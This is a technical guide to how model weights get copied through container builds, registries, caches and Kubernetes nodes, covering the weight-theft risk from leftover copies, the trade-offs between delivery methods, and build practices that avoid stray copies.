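# Model weights in container images: packaging, pull access, leftover copies and removal

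## How container images store and copy model weights

A container image is a packaged file system and some metadata from which a computer can start a program in an isolated environment called a container. Software teams use images because they package a program with its libraries and settings, so it behaves the same on every machine. AI teams use them for model servers, the programs that load a trained model and answer requests with it. Model servers depend on many libraries that must be compatible with each other and with the graphics processor (GPU). *Containerization*, a chapter in a guide to serving models by the model-hosting company Baseten, calls images essential for preserving a working build.

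A model's weights are the numbers produced by training. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who has the files can run the model without going through its owner. Some teams copy the files into the model server's image so that one download delivers both. Engineers call these weights "baked in". Other teams package the weights as a separate image and mount it beside the server. Either way, the weights pass through tools designed to copy files to many machines and keep what they fetch to avoid fetching it again, so copies of the weights accumulate along the way.

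### From build to running server

A hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters (learned numbers), each stored in 2 bytes, has 140 GB of weights.

An engineer writes a Dockerfile, a text file of build instructions, and a build machine runs them in order. Each step that changes files produces a layer, an archive of those changes, and the finished image is a stack of layers. The lowest layers usually come from a ready-made base image, such as those published by the makers of the inference engine vLLM. Later steps add libraries and server code, and one more copies in the weight files. Baseten advises engineers to keep images small because inference images often run to many gigabytes. In this case, a single layer holds 140 gigabytes.

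The build tool computes a digest for every layer. A digest is a SHA-256 hash, a number calculated from the layer's bytes, and in practice no two different layers share one. The tool then writes a manifest, which lists the image's layers by digest. The manifest format is defined in the image specification of the Open Container Initiative (OCI), the industry body behind the common standards for images and registries. Under this specification, a manifest refers to exactly one configuration and possibly many layers, and every reference must include a digest.

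Next the engineer pushes the image, uploading its layers and manifest to a registry, a server that stores and distributes images. Registries divide their contents into repositories, typically one for each application. The engineer also gives the manifest a tag, a readable name such as "v1" that points to it. In OCI's distribution specification, which defines how clients communicate with registries, a stored layer is a "blob", binary content that a client can request by its digest.

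Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on groups of machines called nodes, then deploys the image. The smallest unit it schedules is a pod, which is one or more containers that run together on one node. When a pod is assigned to a node, the kubelet, an agent that runs on every node, has the node's container runtime obtain the image. The runtime, a program such as containerd or CRI-O, fetches the manifest for the tag and then downloads the layers by digest. iximiuz's *How container registries work* reproduces this sequence by hand with plain web requests. The runtime then unpacks the layers, adds a thin writable layer on top and starts the server, which loads the weights from disk into GPU memory.

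Each node pulls and stores images separately, according to the Kubernetes documentation page *Images*, so two nodes that need the same image each keep a copy. The default pull policy is usually IfNotPresent, under which the kubelet skips the download if the image is already on the node. Under the stricter policy, Always, the runtime checks with the registry which digest the tag refers to, but downloads only the layers it lacks.

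Keeping the weights on a node's disk saves the next pod from waiting for a long download. Pulling 140 GB takes nearly two minutes over a fully used link of 10 gigabits per second, and most pulls take longer because they share the link with others. The kubelet also pulls one image at a time unless an administrator changes the setting, so other new images on that node have to wait while the weights download. Leftover weights on a node are therefore primarily an intended performance feature.

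### One layer, many stores

Registries and runtimes can skip a download because they file each layer under its digest, a scheme known as content addressing. OCI describes the digest as a content identifier: it depends on the bytes and on nothing else, neither the file's name nor the server that holds it. The same principle covers the whole image. Quarkslab's *Digging into the OCI image specification* explains that a manifest's own identifier is a hash built from the hashes of the configuration and of the layers. If H stands for SHA-256, L₁ to Lₙ for the layers and C for the configuration, then

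manifest digest = H(a document containing H(C), H(L₁), …, H(Lₙ)).

Changing one byte in a layer changes that layer's digest. Because the manifest lists the layer digests, its text changes too, and so does its own digest. Unchanged layers keep their digests.

Suppose the team fixes a bug in the server code without changing the weights. Only the code layer gets a new digest, so the push sends only that layer. After ten such releases, the repository contains ten manifests and one weight layer, so baking in the weights takes less registry space than it first appears to. But because all ten manifests refer to that weight layer, retiring nine of the releases frees none of its 140 GB.

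Sharing layers saves storage only when the archives match byte for byte, because the digest covers the whole archive and not just the weights. If a second build records a different timestamp for the same weight file, or puts the file in another folder, the digest changes and the registry stores another 140 GB. A small amount of further training has the same effect, because it changes the parameters. Baseten notes that teams build inference images for a specific GPU architecture, so one model may be in several images, and the registry stores its weights again for each archive that differs.

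A client can also ask a registry to "mount" a blob from one repository into another without uploading it again. OCI's conformance tests, which check whether registry software follows the standard, accept either a completed mount or the start of an ordinary upload, so a registry may require an upload instead. If the mount succeeds, requests for that digest in the second repository must succeed too. Mounting saves disk space, but it also lets anyone who can read the second repository read the weights.

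Layers are not deduplicated across separate stores. A digest identifies content but not its location. If registries in Frankfurt and Ohio both list the same digest, each holds a full set of weights, and so does every node disk that has pulled the image. Matching digests prove that the copies are identical and give an administrator one string to search for.

The number of stores a layer is copied to depends on how a team distributes its images. The figures below are invented to illustrate a deployment of the 140 GB model in three regions.

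| Place | Assumed number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Build machines | 4 | Assemble the image and push it |
| Primary registry | 1 | Receives the pushed image |
| Regional replicas | 2 | Registries that receive copies of the primary's images |
| Pull-through caches | 1 in each of 3 regions | Registries that fetch an image from another registry on request and keep a copy |
| Serving nodes | 40 in each region | Pull the image and run the model |

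### What happens when a tag moves

People refer to images by tag, but a registry can also contain images that have no tag. According to Kubernetes' documentation, a tag can be moved to another image, while a digest is fixed. If the team trains a better model and pushes it as "v1" again, the tag then points to the new manifest. The old manifest and its weight layer stay in the registry under their digests, but without a tag they no longer appear in a listing of tags.

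Deleting the tag doesn't remove the weights either. iximiuz removes a manifest's tags and can still fetch the manifest by its digest, and the manifest lists the digest of every layer. Anyone who has read access to the repository and has kept the manifest's digest, perhaps in an old deployment file or a build log, can still pull the weights. Deleting the manifest itself takes a separate request that specifies its digest. According to the reference page *Delete image manifest*, Docker Hub rejects that request while a tag or another image still refers to the manifest.

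Under the IfNotPresent pull policy, a node that already has an image tagged "v1" starts that copy without checking the registry, even if the tag has since been moved to a new image. A node that joins after the change pulls the new image. The Kubernetes documentation warns that moving a tag can leave a mix of pods running old and new code. If the weights are baked into the image, those pods also serve two different models under one name. Specifying the image by digest in the deployment prevents this, but the old copy stays on each node's disk until a clean-up removes it.

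Deleting the weight file from inside a running container only hides it from that container. Changes to a running container, including deletions, go into the thin top layer, and Baseten points out that this layer disappears when the container ends. The 140 GB of weights remain on the node in the layer below, and the next container started from the image can read them again.

### Why each copy of the weights matters

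Surplus copies of a container image waste disk space, and if the image holds proprietary weights, they can also be stolen. A thief needs little besides the file to run the model. A 2024 report by RAND, an American research organisation, draws on interviews with 32 experts and compares training a frontier model with running stolen weights. Training requires data, know-how and computing power, and reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running stolen weights requires computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that models process), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which an attacker might infer from the weights themselves. These prices are two years old, but the gap is so wide that the exact figures hardly matter. The thief can also work offline, where the owner cannot monitor use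 or close an account, and nobody can recall the file.

A serving image makes the second requirement even easier to meet. If the weights are built into it, the image also contains the inference engine, matching libraries and configuration needed to run them, so it saves a thief the same day of setup that it saves the owner's engineers.

RAND lists the use of additional, less secure copies among its 38 ways to steal weights. Some of these copies are made on purpose, such as backups that the security team does not know about or has not protected well. Others survive by accident, such as files left over from training or a researcher's forgotten temporary copy. RAND notes that an attacker needs only one of them, however well the owner guards the main copy. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a later proposal by Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, lists the same route. The incidents that RAND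 cites here involve other data, including Uber's user databases, which attackers reached through backups in a less secure environment, so the evidence for weights is by analogy. The analogy is close for container images, because an untagged layer in a registry or an old image on an idle node is the kind of copy that people forget.

RAND recommends centralising all copies of the weights on a limited number of access-controlled and monitored systems. It places this advice at the second of its five security levels, which is meant to stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals, and calls it a prerequisite for many other controls. The experts largely agreed on the first two levels and disagreed mainly about the higher ones, so limiting copies is among the report's less disputed recommendations.

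The advice to keep few copies of the weights is harder to follow in a serving fleet than in a research laboratory, because every node that answers requests needs access to the weights and a busy service needs many nodes. A team can still delete copies that serve no requests without loss, such as the one left on a build machine after the push. The number of copies is also a poor measure of risk, since nodes with the same configuration share the same weaknesses. The fortieth such node probably adds less danger than a single copy in a test registry that half the company can read.

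RAND also assumes that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to spot. That may be true of a laptop that suddenly downloads 140 GB, but size offers less protection in a system that moves the same 140 GB from registries to nodes every day, because an extra pull looks like any other.

The most recent guidance on where copies may exist is much stricter. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from March, would confine the most sensitive weights to "Weight Enclaves", isolated systems that each occupy a single physical facility. A physical limit on outbound bandwidth is meant to keep weights from leaking even if other defences fail, and any larger transfer would have to use encrypted physical media. These restrictions would all but rule out automatic replication of an image between regions. But the draft addresses attacks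 by the most capable states, and its main use case is a laboratory close to automating its own research, where serving customers matters less. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), published in August, proposes purpose-built facilities to defend against the same class of attacker and acknowledges that limited connectivity and fixed software restrict their general use. For a company with an ordinary commercial model, the 2024 advice remains the more practical standard.

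According to a summary by the security association ASIS, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, issued in July 2025, calls on providers to keep a secure internal record of all devices and locations that store an unreleased model's parameters, and to prevent copying to unmanaged devices. A team that ships weights in images would have to include its caches and node disks in that record, even though no engineer chose to put copies there. The duty to protect the weights ends once they are public, and RAND likewise sees no value in guarding particular copies of a model that anyone can download. The code's protections apply to private weights until the owner has securely deleted them.

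## Choosing between baked-in weights, a separate model image and a download at start-up

The number of places a provider has to list in such a record depends largely on how the weights reach the serving machines. A team can bake the weights into the server's container image, ship them in a separate model image, or keep them in ordinary storage and have each server download them when it starts. In all three cases, anyone who can run commands inside the server's container can copy the weights, because the server has to read them. The choice affects which other systems hold the weights on the way and what those systems keep afterwards.

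### How each method works

Baked-in weights need the fewest extra components on the node, but they put most of the work into the build. Google Cloud's *Best practices* for AI inference on Cloud Run, its service for running containers, recommend the method mainly for models under 10 GB and warn that network throughput can slow the build for larger ones. KAITO, an open-source tool for deploying models on Kubernetes, abandoned the method because builds were slow. According to KAITO's *Model As OCI Artifacts*, building an image with a large model such as Falcon-40B took nearly two hours, and removing the weights cut that to minutes. Patching a library in a layer beneath the weights can force another such build, and each build passes the weights through a build machine again.

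A model image keeps the weights separate from the server program, so one general-purpose vLLM image can serve any number of models. KServe, a platform for serving models on Kubernetes, does this with a helper container called a modelcar. KServe's *Serving models with OCI images* describes how an engineer copies the model files onto a minimal base image and pushes the result to a registry. KServe starts that image as a second container in the server's pod and lets the containers see each other's processes. Linux exposes each running process's file system through the /proc folder, so the helper can create a link on a small shared volume that leads through /proc to its own model folder. The server follows the link and reads the weights without making a second copy.

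In early versions, the server could start before the modelcar was ready. According to KServe's *Announcing*, version 0.14 addressed this by also running the model image as an init container. An init container has to finish before the pod's main containers start, so the node already has the image by then.

Kubernetes can now mount a model image without a helper. In the design for image volumes, described in Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), the pod's specification names the image as a volume, and the kubelet calls the runtime to pull it. The runtime then merges the layers into one directory and mounts it read-only in each container that requests it. Kubernetes (2024) introduced the feature as alpha, or experimental, in v1.31, and Kubernetes (2026) declared it stable in v1.36, released in April 2026. Sources disagree on when image volumes became enabled by default, so teams on older clusters may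 need to check their settings. *Cloud-Native AI Model Management and Distribution for Inference Workloads* (Qi, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) gives v1.33, but the v1.34 edition of Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod* still lists them as disabled by default, and KEP-4639 gives v1.35.

KAITO also keeps weights in a registry, as an OCI artifact, which uses the image format for content other than a runnable program. An init container downloads the artifact with ORAS, a client for storing arbitrary files in registries. KAITO caches the weights on the node's fast local disks if the node has any. If a model is too large for a registry, KAITO downloads it directly from Hugging Face, the main public model hub.

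ModelPack, a specification from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, standardises the contents of model artifacts. The example manifest that Qi and colleagues give has separate layers for weight files, configuration, code and documentation. It marks the weight layers as "raw", meaning each holds a file without an archive around it. Two builds that package the same weight file therefore share one stored layer, even if timestamps or folder names differ.

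KServe's original method was to download the weights at start-up, with an init container fetching the files from a storage bucket or a web address before the server starts. Google Cloud recommends a download for large models on Cloud Run, where a program can copy the files from Cloud Storage or mount the storage bucket as a folder. The registry never holds the weights, but the storage must be reachable at every start, and a private model requires a credential.

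### When delivery time matters

Engineers often choose a method for its speed in a cold start, the launch of a server on a node that has nothing cached. In *Dissecting LLM Container Cold-Start* (April 2026), the Microsoft blogger robcronin published timings from an Nvidia A100 GPU on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, with its 8 billion parameters reduced to about 4 bits each. The images had the weights baked in and came from a registry in the same region. Before each run the tester stopped containerd, wiped its stored data and cleared the machine's file cache.

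| Engine and image | Pull | Server start-up | First answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, gzip-compressed | 140.8 s | 176.0 s | 0.16 s | 317.2 s |
| vLLM, uncompressed | 129.9 s | 180.8 s | 0.16 s | 310.9 s |
| llama.cpp, gzip-compressed | 88.3 s | 5.3 s | 45.1 s | 138.8 s |
| llama.cpp, uncompressed | 56.3 s | 2.0 s | 44.2 s | 102.4 s |

vLLM spent more than half of the total on its own preparations, such as compiling the model for the GPU and reserving memory, so a faster pull barely helped. llama.cpp, a lean engine written in C++, starts in seconds and loads the weights when the first request arrives. Its pull was the largest item, and dropping compression made the whole cold start 1.35 times faster. The 4-bit weights were already so dense that gzip didn't shrink them at all, yet the node still had to decompress them.

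Each figure is the mean of only two or three runs, and robcronin claims statistical significance only for the llama.cpp result. The test also didn't cover weights on a mounted volume or any model above 8 billion parameters, so its results can't show whether an image or a download is better for a large model.

Other measurements confirm that vLLM's own start-up is long, but the times differ. In *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), cold starts took 57 to 85 seconds for models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, even with the weights already on the server's local disk. Loading the weights accounted for only 5–11% of that time. For one 7-billion-parameter model, loading took 6.9 of 74.3 seconds and compilation took 24.4. *Breaking the Ice* (Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang, 2026) reports about 20 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model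 on a newer H100 GPU, with the weights already in the machine's main memory. It also reports that start-up times varied more than fourfold across nine major vLLM releases, so a team has to time its own version. Saving the compiled results avoids some of this work, and robcronin reports restarts of 45 to 60 seconds in production clusters that do so.

To measure how model delivery affects start-up time, Kliukovkin (2026), in *The Lazy Pod That Lies*, served a tiny model through KServe on Amazon's cloud and padded its files with random data to 2, 14 or 140 GB. Delivery therefore accounted for most of the difference in start-up time between sizes. The table gives the time from the deployment command to the first prediction.

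| Delivery method | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image with one gzip layer | 24.5 s | 72.4 s | 573.0 s |
| Image with eight gzip layers | 21.4 s | 57.8 s | 448.4 s |
| Image with eight zstd layers | 20.6 s | 52.7 s | 392.5 s |
| Download from object storage (one run per size) | 22.8 s | 60.9 s | 461.2 s |
| Lazily loaded image (eStargz) | 16.9 s | 17.4 s | 17.6 s |

The download took about as long as pulling an image split into eight gzip layers, so a team has little reason to choose between them on speed. Model size and the node's cache affect start-up time far more. With the image already on the node, the server answered in about 11 seconds at every size. For a 140 GB model, a leftover copy saves between six and nine minutes per start.

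In these tests, each additional gigabyte of an ordinary image added 2.7 to 4 seconds to delivery. vLLM took 75 to 176 seconds to start in the tests by Kim and colleagues and by robcronin, which is about as long as delivering 20 to 65 GB at that rate. By this rough estimate, which combines results from different machines, saving vLLM's compiled results helps more for images under 20 GB, and faster delivery helps more for images over 65 GB.

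The range is higher on faster nodes. *Bounded-Memory Parallel Image Pulling for Large Container Images* (Vellore Rajakumar, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports pull times for containerd on a machine with a network link of up to 100 gigabits per second. Pulling 5 GiB of incompressible data took 17 seconds, but pulling a 7 GiB image of real machine-learning software took 114 seconds. A single processor core has to decompress each layer, and software libraries expand about threefold when the node unpacks them, while weights barely expand. Taking the weights out of the serving image therefore leaves the part that is slowest to pull per gigabyte. Amazon's own vLLM image, which holds libraries and server code, is still 9.7 GiB compressed.

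Lazy loading, in the last row of Kliukovkin's table, mounts an image immediately and fetches its contents when a program reads them. The tiny test model needed almost none of the image's padding, but a language-model server reads all of its weights. A full read of 14 GB through the lazy mount took 105 seconds, longer than the ordinary pull. Robcronin tried another lazy loader, Nydus, which cut llama.cpp's cold start to 78 seconds with prefetching but lengthened it to 223 seconds without it. With vLLM, start-up alone took more than 900 seconds.

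Lazy loading also introduces a new kind of failure. Kliukovkin filled the node's shared cache using only legitimate reads. One server passed every health check for 196 seconds while the loader was already logging errors. Under heavier load, 67% to 94% of the model files became unreadable.

### Versions and signatures

Registry packaging has a clearer advantage in keeping track of versions. A model image has a digest, and its owner can attach a cryptographic signature that shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since. Harbor, an open-source registry, can block downloads of artifacts that lack a valid signature, according to Qi and colleagues, two of whom maintain the ModelPack tools. Robcronin recommends signed artifacts over mounted volumes for the same reason. Support for signature checks on the node has been slower to arrive. CNCF's *How OCI artifacts will drive future AI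 use cases* reported in August 2025 that CRI-O could not yet fully validate signatures on artifacts, so teams using it had to check them elsewhere, such as in the registry.

Qi and colleagues criticise object storage for weak version management and a lack of structured metadata. Google Cloud describes a versioned model in a storage bucket as a single auditable source that several services can share without duplicating it. Both can be right, because a bucket can hold dated versions but a team has to add its own check, for example by recording each file's SHA-256 hash and comparing it after every download. Downloading straight from a public hub is the weakest option here, since Google warns that the model behind an address can change and that the service may fail to start if the hub is down.

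Signatures protect a model's users from tampered copies, but they don't keep the weights secret, because a stolen file runs just as well with or without a valid signature.

### Who can read the weights

Moving the weights out of the serving image does not necessarily secure them, even though the Kubernetes proposal KEP-4639 gives "reducing vulnerabilities" as a benefit of keeping files out of the main image.

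With baked-in weights, everyone who can pull the server image also gets the model, including developers fixing a bug in the server code and automated scanners that check its libraries. A separate repository lets the owner grant access to the model separately. Qi and colleagues would configure Harbor so that the engineers who produce a model can push it and the inference services can only pull it. A contractor can then work on the server without access to the model. KEP-4639 describes a similar arrangement in which a company runs a public malware scanner and mounts its private malware signatures beside it.

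A separate model image restricts access to the weights only if the pull credentials are restricted too. Kubernetes uses the same registry authentication for image volumes as for container images, so a credential that covers every repository can pull both the server and the weights. Rules about which images may run in a cluster can also miss a model image, because an image volume appears in a different field of the pod's specification. KEP-4639 warns that administrators have to update their existing image checks to cover this field. Until they do, anyone allowed to create pods can mount the weights in a container of their choice, provided the pod is authorized to pull them.

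A modelcar exposes the weights a little more widely inside the pod. The link through /proc works because the containers can see each other's processes, so another container in the pod, such as a logging agent, may be able to follow it if it runs under the same user ID or with high privileges. File permissions offer little protection, because the build instructions in Red Hat's *Storing models* make the model files readable to every user to suit a platform that runs containers under random user IDs. An image volume is safer because only the containers that mount it can see the files.

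When a container downloads its weights at start-up, the main concern is the credential. Hugging Face requires a token for restricted models. In the *Security* guide for its inference containers, Intel advises against putting this token in an image, a committed file or the shell's command history, and prefers a Kubernetes secret. The server needs the token only during the download, so an init container can hold it without sharing it with the serving container. An attacker who breaks into the server can still copy the weights from disk, but can't use the token to fetch the owner's other models.

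Developers can also give a container their Hugging Face token by accident. Hugging Face's login command saves the token in the same folder as the downloaded models, so mounting that folder to reuse the models gives the container the developer's access rights. On Cloud Run, a program can get credentials from Google's metadata server, so the team does not need to store a token. Code that an attacker runs in the same container could presumably request the same credentials.

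### Access records and leftover copies

Harbor logs every pull, push and deletion, but the log is a poor measure of use because a node that already has the model image can start ten more servers without another pull. Qi and colleagues also combine Harbor with Dragonfly, a tool that lets nodes pass pieces of a model directly to each other. In their example, 500 nodes fetch a 1 TB model this way. Most of that traffic bypasses the registry, so its log may not show every node that holds the weights.

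Downloading the weights at start-up without caching them gives a cleaner record, because each server start produces one set of requests to the storage service. If the team has turned on access logging, it can compare downloads with starts. A download that matches no start deserves investigation. This comparison stops working once nodes cache the files.

After shutdown, baked-in weights and model images stay in the node's image store. According to KEP-4639, the kubelet treats an image volume's content like any other unused image and removes it when the disk fills up or, if an administrator has set an age limit, when it reaches that limit. Modelcars depend on this delayed removal, and KServe recommends a fixed tag such as "1.0" so that nodes reuse the stored copy.

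Weights that a server downloads into memory disappear when it stops. Google's method for Cloud Run works this way and needs enough memory to hold the files. Teams with large models rarely want to repeat a download of several minutes at every start, so they add a cache. KServe's model cache, an alpha feature of version 0.14, stores chosen models on the disks of GPU nodes. Intel's containers can reuse a mounted cache folder, and KAITO caches weights on separate volumes. A command that removes container images doesn't delete any of these copies, so a cached download is harder to clean up than an ordinary model image.

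Lazy loaders add their own caches. Kliukovkin found in testing that two caches belonging to containerd and SOCI, Amazon's lazy loader, survived the standard command for removing images. Kim and colleagues propose having the first server publish a model's weights to a memory pool shared by the whole cluster, so that other servers can load them directly from it. This made cold starts 4.1 to 5.2 times faster in their experiments, but it also makes the weights accessible to machines that have never served the model.

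### Matching the method to the model

Moving weights out of the serving image therefore solves only the problem of giving the model to people and programs that need just the server. It doesn't reduce the number of nodes that store the weights, and it helps almost nothing if the same credential opens both repositories.

The weights of a public model don't need to be kept secret, so the team can choose the most convenient option. The main risks are that the file is tampered with or changed without notice, and that the model hub fails during a busy hour. The team can detect a changed file by checking its digest or signature, and can avoid depending on the hub by keeping a copy in its own storage.

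A licensed or fine-tuned model usually has some commercial value, and a licence may require the team to delete it later. An image volume from a dedicated repository suits such a model because it gives the team exact versions and separate access rights, and leftover copies stay in a store that Kubernetes already manages. On a cluster too old for image volumes, a modelcar is an acceptable substitute if the pod contains no containers from other teams.

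The case for a download is strongest for a proprietary frontier model, whose owner has the most reason to follow RAND's advice to centralise copies. A restricted storage service can hold the only permanent copy outside the training systems, which keeps the weights out of registries, replicas and mirrors. But a download with a broad, long-lived token and a permanent disk cache would be worse than a well-run image volume. The method is worth using only if the credential gives access to one model and the files are deleted when the server shuts down. Each start then takes minutes longer, so the owner has to keep spare servers running instead of launching them on demand. That expense is small compared with the cost of training the model, but it is a daily burden for the operations team.

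| Model | Suggested method | Reason | Remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Baked-in weights below about 10 GB; above that, a model image or a download from the team's own storage | Convenience and reliable starts | Fix the version by digest or hash; clear old copies to save disk space |
| Licensed or fine-tuned | Image volume from a dedicated private repository | Separate access rights and exact versions | Restrict pull credentials; extend image rules to volumes; remove old images from nodes |
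| Proprietary frontier | Download from restricted storage into memory or temporary disk, with no permanent cache | Fewest lasting copies, and a record of each delivery | Limit the credential to one model and keep it out of the server; compare downloads with starts; pay for spare servers |

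## Building the image without leaving weights in build caches

A team that ships weights through a registry usually has to build an image first, whether it puts the weights in the server's image or packages them separately. Build tools save the result of each step so that the next build can skip it. This works well for software libraries, which are slow to install and rarely secret, but caching weights can leave several copies on a machine that only needed them to build the image.

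### Where a build leaves copies

Docker builds images with an engine called BuildKit. Suppose an engineer puts the 140 GB of weights into a build directory on a continuous integration (CI) machine, which builds and tests code automatically after every change. The directory holds the first copy. When the Dockerfile copies the files into the image, BuildKit transfers a second copy to its own storage and keeps it, so the next build transfers only what has changed. It then writes a third copy into a layer, which it keeps in its local cache. If the engineer also loads the finished image into Docker's image store to test it, the machine may hold a fourth copy.

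Weights can also get into an image by accident. The instruction `COPY . /app` copies everything in the build directory, including a model file that someone left there after an experiment. Listing the model folder in `.dockerignore` prevents this, because BuildKit then doesn't transfer the folder.

Some Dockerfiles download weights during the build into a cache mount, a folder that BuildKit attaches to one step and keeps for later builds. The files never enter a layer, so inspecting the image won't reveal them, but they stay in the builder's storage. BuildKit identifies a cache mount by its path unless the Dockerfile gives it another name, so on a shared builder, another project's Dockerfile can mount the same path and read the weights.

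Many CI machines start each job with an empty disk, so a local cache doesn't help. BuildKit can instead export its cache after one build and import it before the next. Docker's *Cache storage backends* lists six destinations: the image itself, a separate image in a registry, a local directory, the cache service of GitHub Actions (GitHub's CI product), Amazon's S3 storage and Microsoft's Azure Blob Storage. Exporting to any of these except the first puts the weights in another location with its own access rules.

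Companies that run their own CI machines often reuse them, so copies of the weights pile up from job to job. Docker generally keeps unused images until someone removes them. By default, `docker image prune` removes only "dangling" images, which have no tag. If the CI job tagged the serving image before pushing it, the image and its weights stay on the machine.

### A deleted file stays in the earlier layer

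A team may want to ship only a smaller version of its model. In the Dockerfile below, `quantize` stands for a program that reduces each weight from 16 bits to 4, which shrinks the model from 140 GB to 35 GB. The next line deletes the original.

```
FROM server-base
COPY model/ /models/full/
RUN quantize /models/full /models/small
RUN rm -r /models/full
COPY server.py /app/
```

Only the 35 GB model is visible inside a container started from this image, but the image still contains the full-precision original. OCI's *Image Layer Filesystem Changeset*, the part of the image specification that defines layers, represents a deletion as a "whiteout", an empty file whose name begins with ".wh.". The `rm` step therefore adds a tiny layer containing `/models/.wh.full`, and the runtime hides the folder when it stacks the layers. The layer with the original weights doesn't change. Anyone who can pull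 the image can download that layer, unpack it with an ordinary archive program and run the full-precision model.

The command `docker history` shows the problem by listing what each step added, newest first. For this image it would show roughly the following, above the base image's layers.

| Step | Size |
|---|---|
| `COPY server.py /app/` | 12 kB |
| `RUN rm -r /models/full` | 0 B |
| `RUN quantize /models/full /models/small` | 35 GB |
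| `COPY model/ /models/full/` | 140 GB |

An auditor who doesn't have the Dockerfile can compare the total size of the layers with the space the files take up in a container. Here the two differ by 140 GB. If the image is in a registry, its manifest lists the size of every layer, so the auditor can find a suspicious one without pulling the whole image. The auditor can then download that layer and list its file names to see whether it contains the weights.

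Deleting a file keeps it out of the image if the same build step created it, because that step's layer then never contains the file. A single `RUN` instruction that downloads the original model, converts it to a smaller one and deletes the original leaves only the smaller model in the image.

Changing permissions can also duplicate weights. In OCI images, a change to a file's attributes counts as a modification, and a layer contains modified files in full. Running `chmod` on the model folder in a separate step therefore adds another 140 GB. Setting the permissions during the copy with `COPY --chmod` avoids the extra layer.

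### Multi-stage builds and the two cache modes

A multi-stage build separates preparation from the image the team ships. Each `FROM` line starts a new stage, and only the last stage becomes the image.

```
FROM tools AS convert
COPY model/ /full/
RUN quantize /full /small

FROM server-base
COPY --from=convert /small/ /models/
COPY server.py /app/
```

This image contains the 35 GB model but no copy of the original, so people who pull it can't recover the full weights. However, the builder still keeps the first stage's layers in its local cache.

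The export mode determines whether BuildKit exports those layers. In "min" mode, the default, it exports only the layers in the finished image, while in "max" mode it exports the layers of every step, including those of intermediate stages. For the Dockerfile above, a "min" cache holds 35 GB of weights. A "max" cache holds 210 GB, made up of the original weights, the output of `quantize` and the copy in the final stage.

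Docker notes that "max" makes a later build more likely to find the step it needs. Most examples in Docker's *Cache management with GitHub Actions* use it, so an engineer who copies one will export intermediate weights without having decided to. The registry cache example is the riskiest for a private model because it stores the "max" cache under the tag "buildcache" in the same repository as the image. A customer with permission to pull the 4-bit model from that repository could therefore also pull the cache and extract the original.

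Using "min" closes that gap for intermediate files, but weights in the final image are still cached, because the "min" cache includes that image's layers. The inline cache, which BuildKit stores in the image itself, supports only "min" and leaves no separate cache to clean up. A team that needs "max" for slow software steps can put its cache in a repository that only the build system can read, but it also has to clean that repository regularly. Each export to the same tag replaces the cache that the next build will import, but the previous manifest and its layers can remain in the registry, as with any tag that moves.

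### When a code change creates a second weight layer

A builder that keeps no old layers may have to rebuild the weight layer. This can add another 140 GB to the registry, depending on the order of the build steps and the file timestamps.

When the input to a step changes, Docker reruns that step and all the steps after it. If the Dockerfile copies the server code before the weights, every bug fix in the code forces the builder to copy 140 GB of weights again. Copying the weights first and the code last avoids this. Updating the base image would normally still rerun both copies. `COPY --link` makes a copied layer independent of the layers beneath it, so BuildKit can reuse the weight layer when the base image changes.

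A rerun adds nothing to the registry if it reproduces the old archive exactly, including each file's modification time, owner and permissions. But a fresh download or Git checkout normally sets the weight files' modification times to the current time. According to Docker's *Build cache invalidation*, BuildKit ignores modification times when it checks whether it can reuse a `COPY` step, so the new times can change the digest only on a machine that doesn't have the layer in its cache.

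| Position of the weights | Cached layer available | Timestamps fixed | Result of a code change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the code | Yes | No | The builder reuses the layer |
| Before the code | No | No | Probably a second 140 GB layer |
| Before the code | No | Yes | A slow rebuild, but the same digest |
| After the code | Yes, but the code change invalidates it | No | Possibly a second 140 GB layer |
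| After the code | Yes, but the code change invalidates it | Yes | A slow rebuild, but the same digest |

Since version 0.13, BuildKit can apply the date in the `SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH` variable to files in the image, using the option `rewrite-timestamp=true`. Reproducible Builds' *SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH* explains that the option is off by default because rewriting layers takes extra work. With 140 GB, that work is considerable.

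For weight files, a date that stays the same across releases, such as the day the model was finished, is safer than the date of the latest Git commit. BuildKit's example uses the commit date, which is sensible for software, but every code fix is a new commit and may change the dates on the weight files. If those dates change, the registry receives a new weight layer.

Fixed dates don't guarantee the same digest if the build tool changes. In *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026), Dangerzone's developers, who make a tool for safely opening suspicious documents, built the same Dockerfile with Docker and then with Podman, an alternative to Docker. The digests differed, and a comparison tool printed 847 lines of differences, mostly because Podman had put the files into the archives in another order. Docker's own settings can also matter: in a mailing list post, *Paper on reproducible Docker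 images*, cen (2026) reported that timestamp rewriting worked only after switching to a different type of builder.

A simpler approach is to build the weight layer only once. A team can build one image with the base software and the weights, then refer to it by digest in the `FROM` line of every later Dockerfile. Code releases then add small layers on top of the unchanged weight layer. Keeping the weights in a separate model image also avoids rebuilding them, and it lets the team update the base software without touching the weights.

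### Download tokens and direct transfers to the registry

If the Dockerfile downloads a private model, the build needs a token. Passing it as a build argument or copying it in as a file can leave the token in the image, and Docker warns against both. A secret mount makes the token available to one step as a temporary file instead:

```
RUN --mount=type=secret,id=hf_token \
    HF_TOKEN=$(cat /run/secrets/hf_token) \
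    hf download example/private-model --revision 4f2a91c --local-dir /models
```

According to Docker, the contents of a build secret don't become part of the build cache. A Hugging Face token passed as a secret can still leak if the build step runs Hugging Face's login command, because the command saves the token in the layer.

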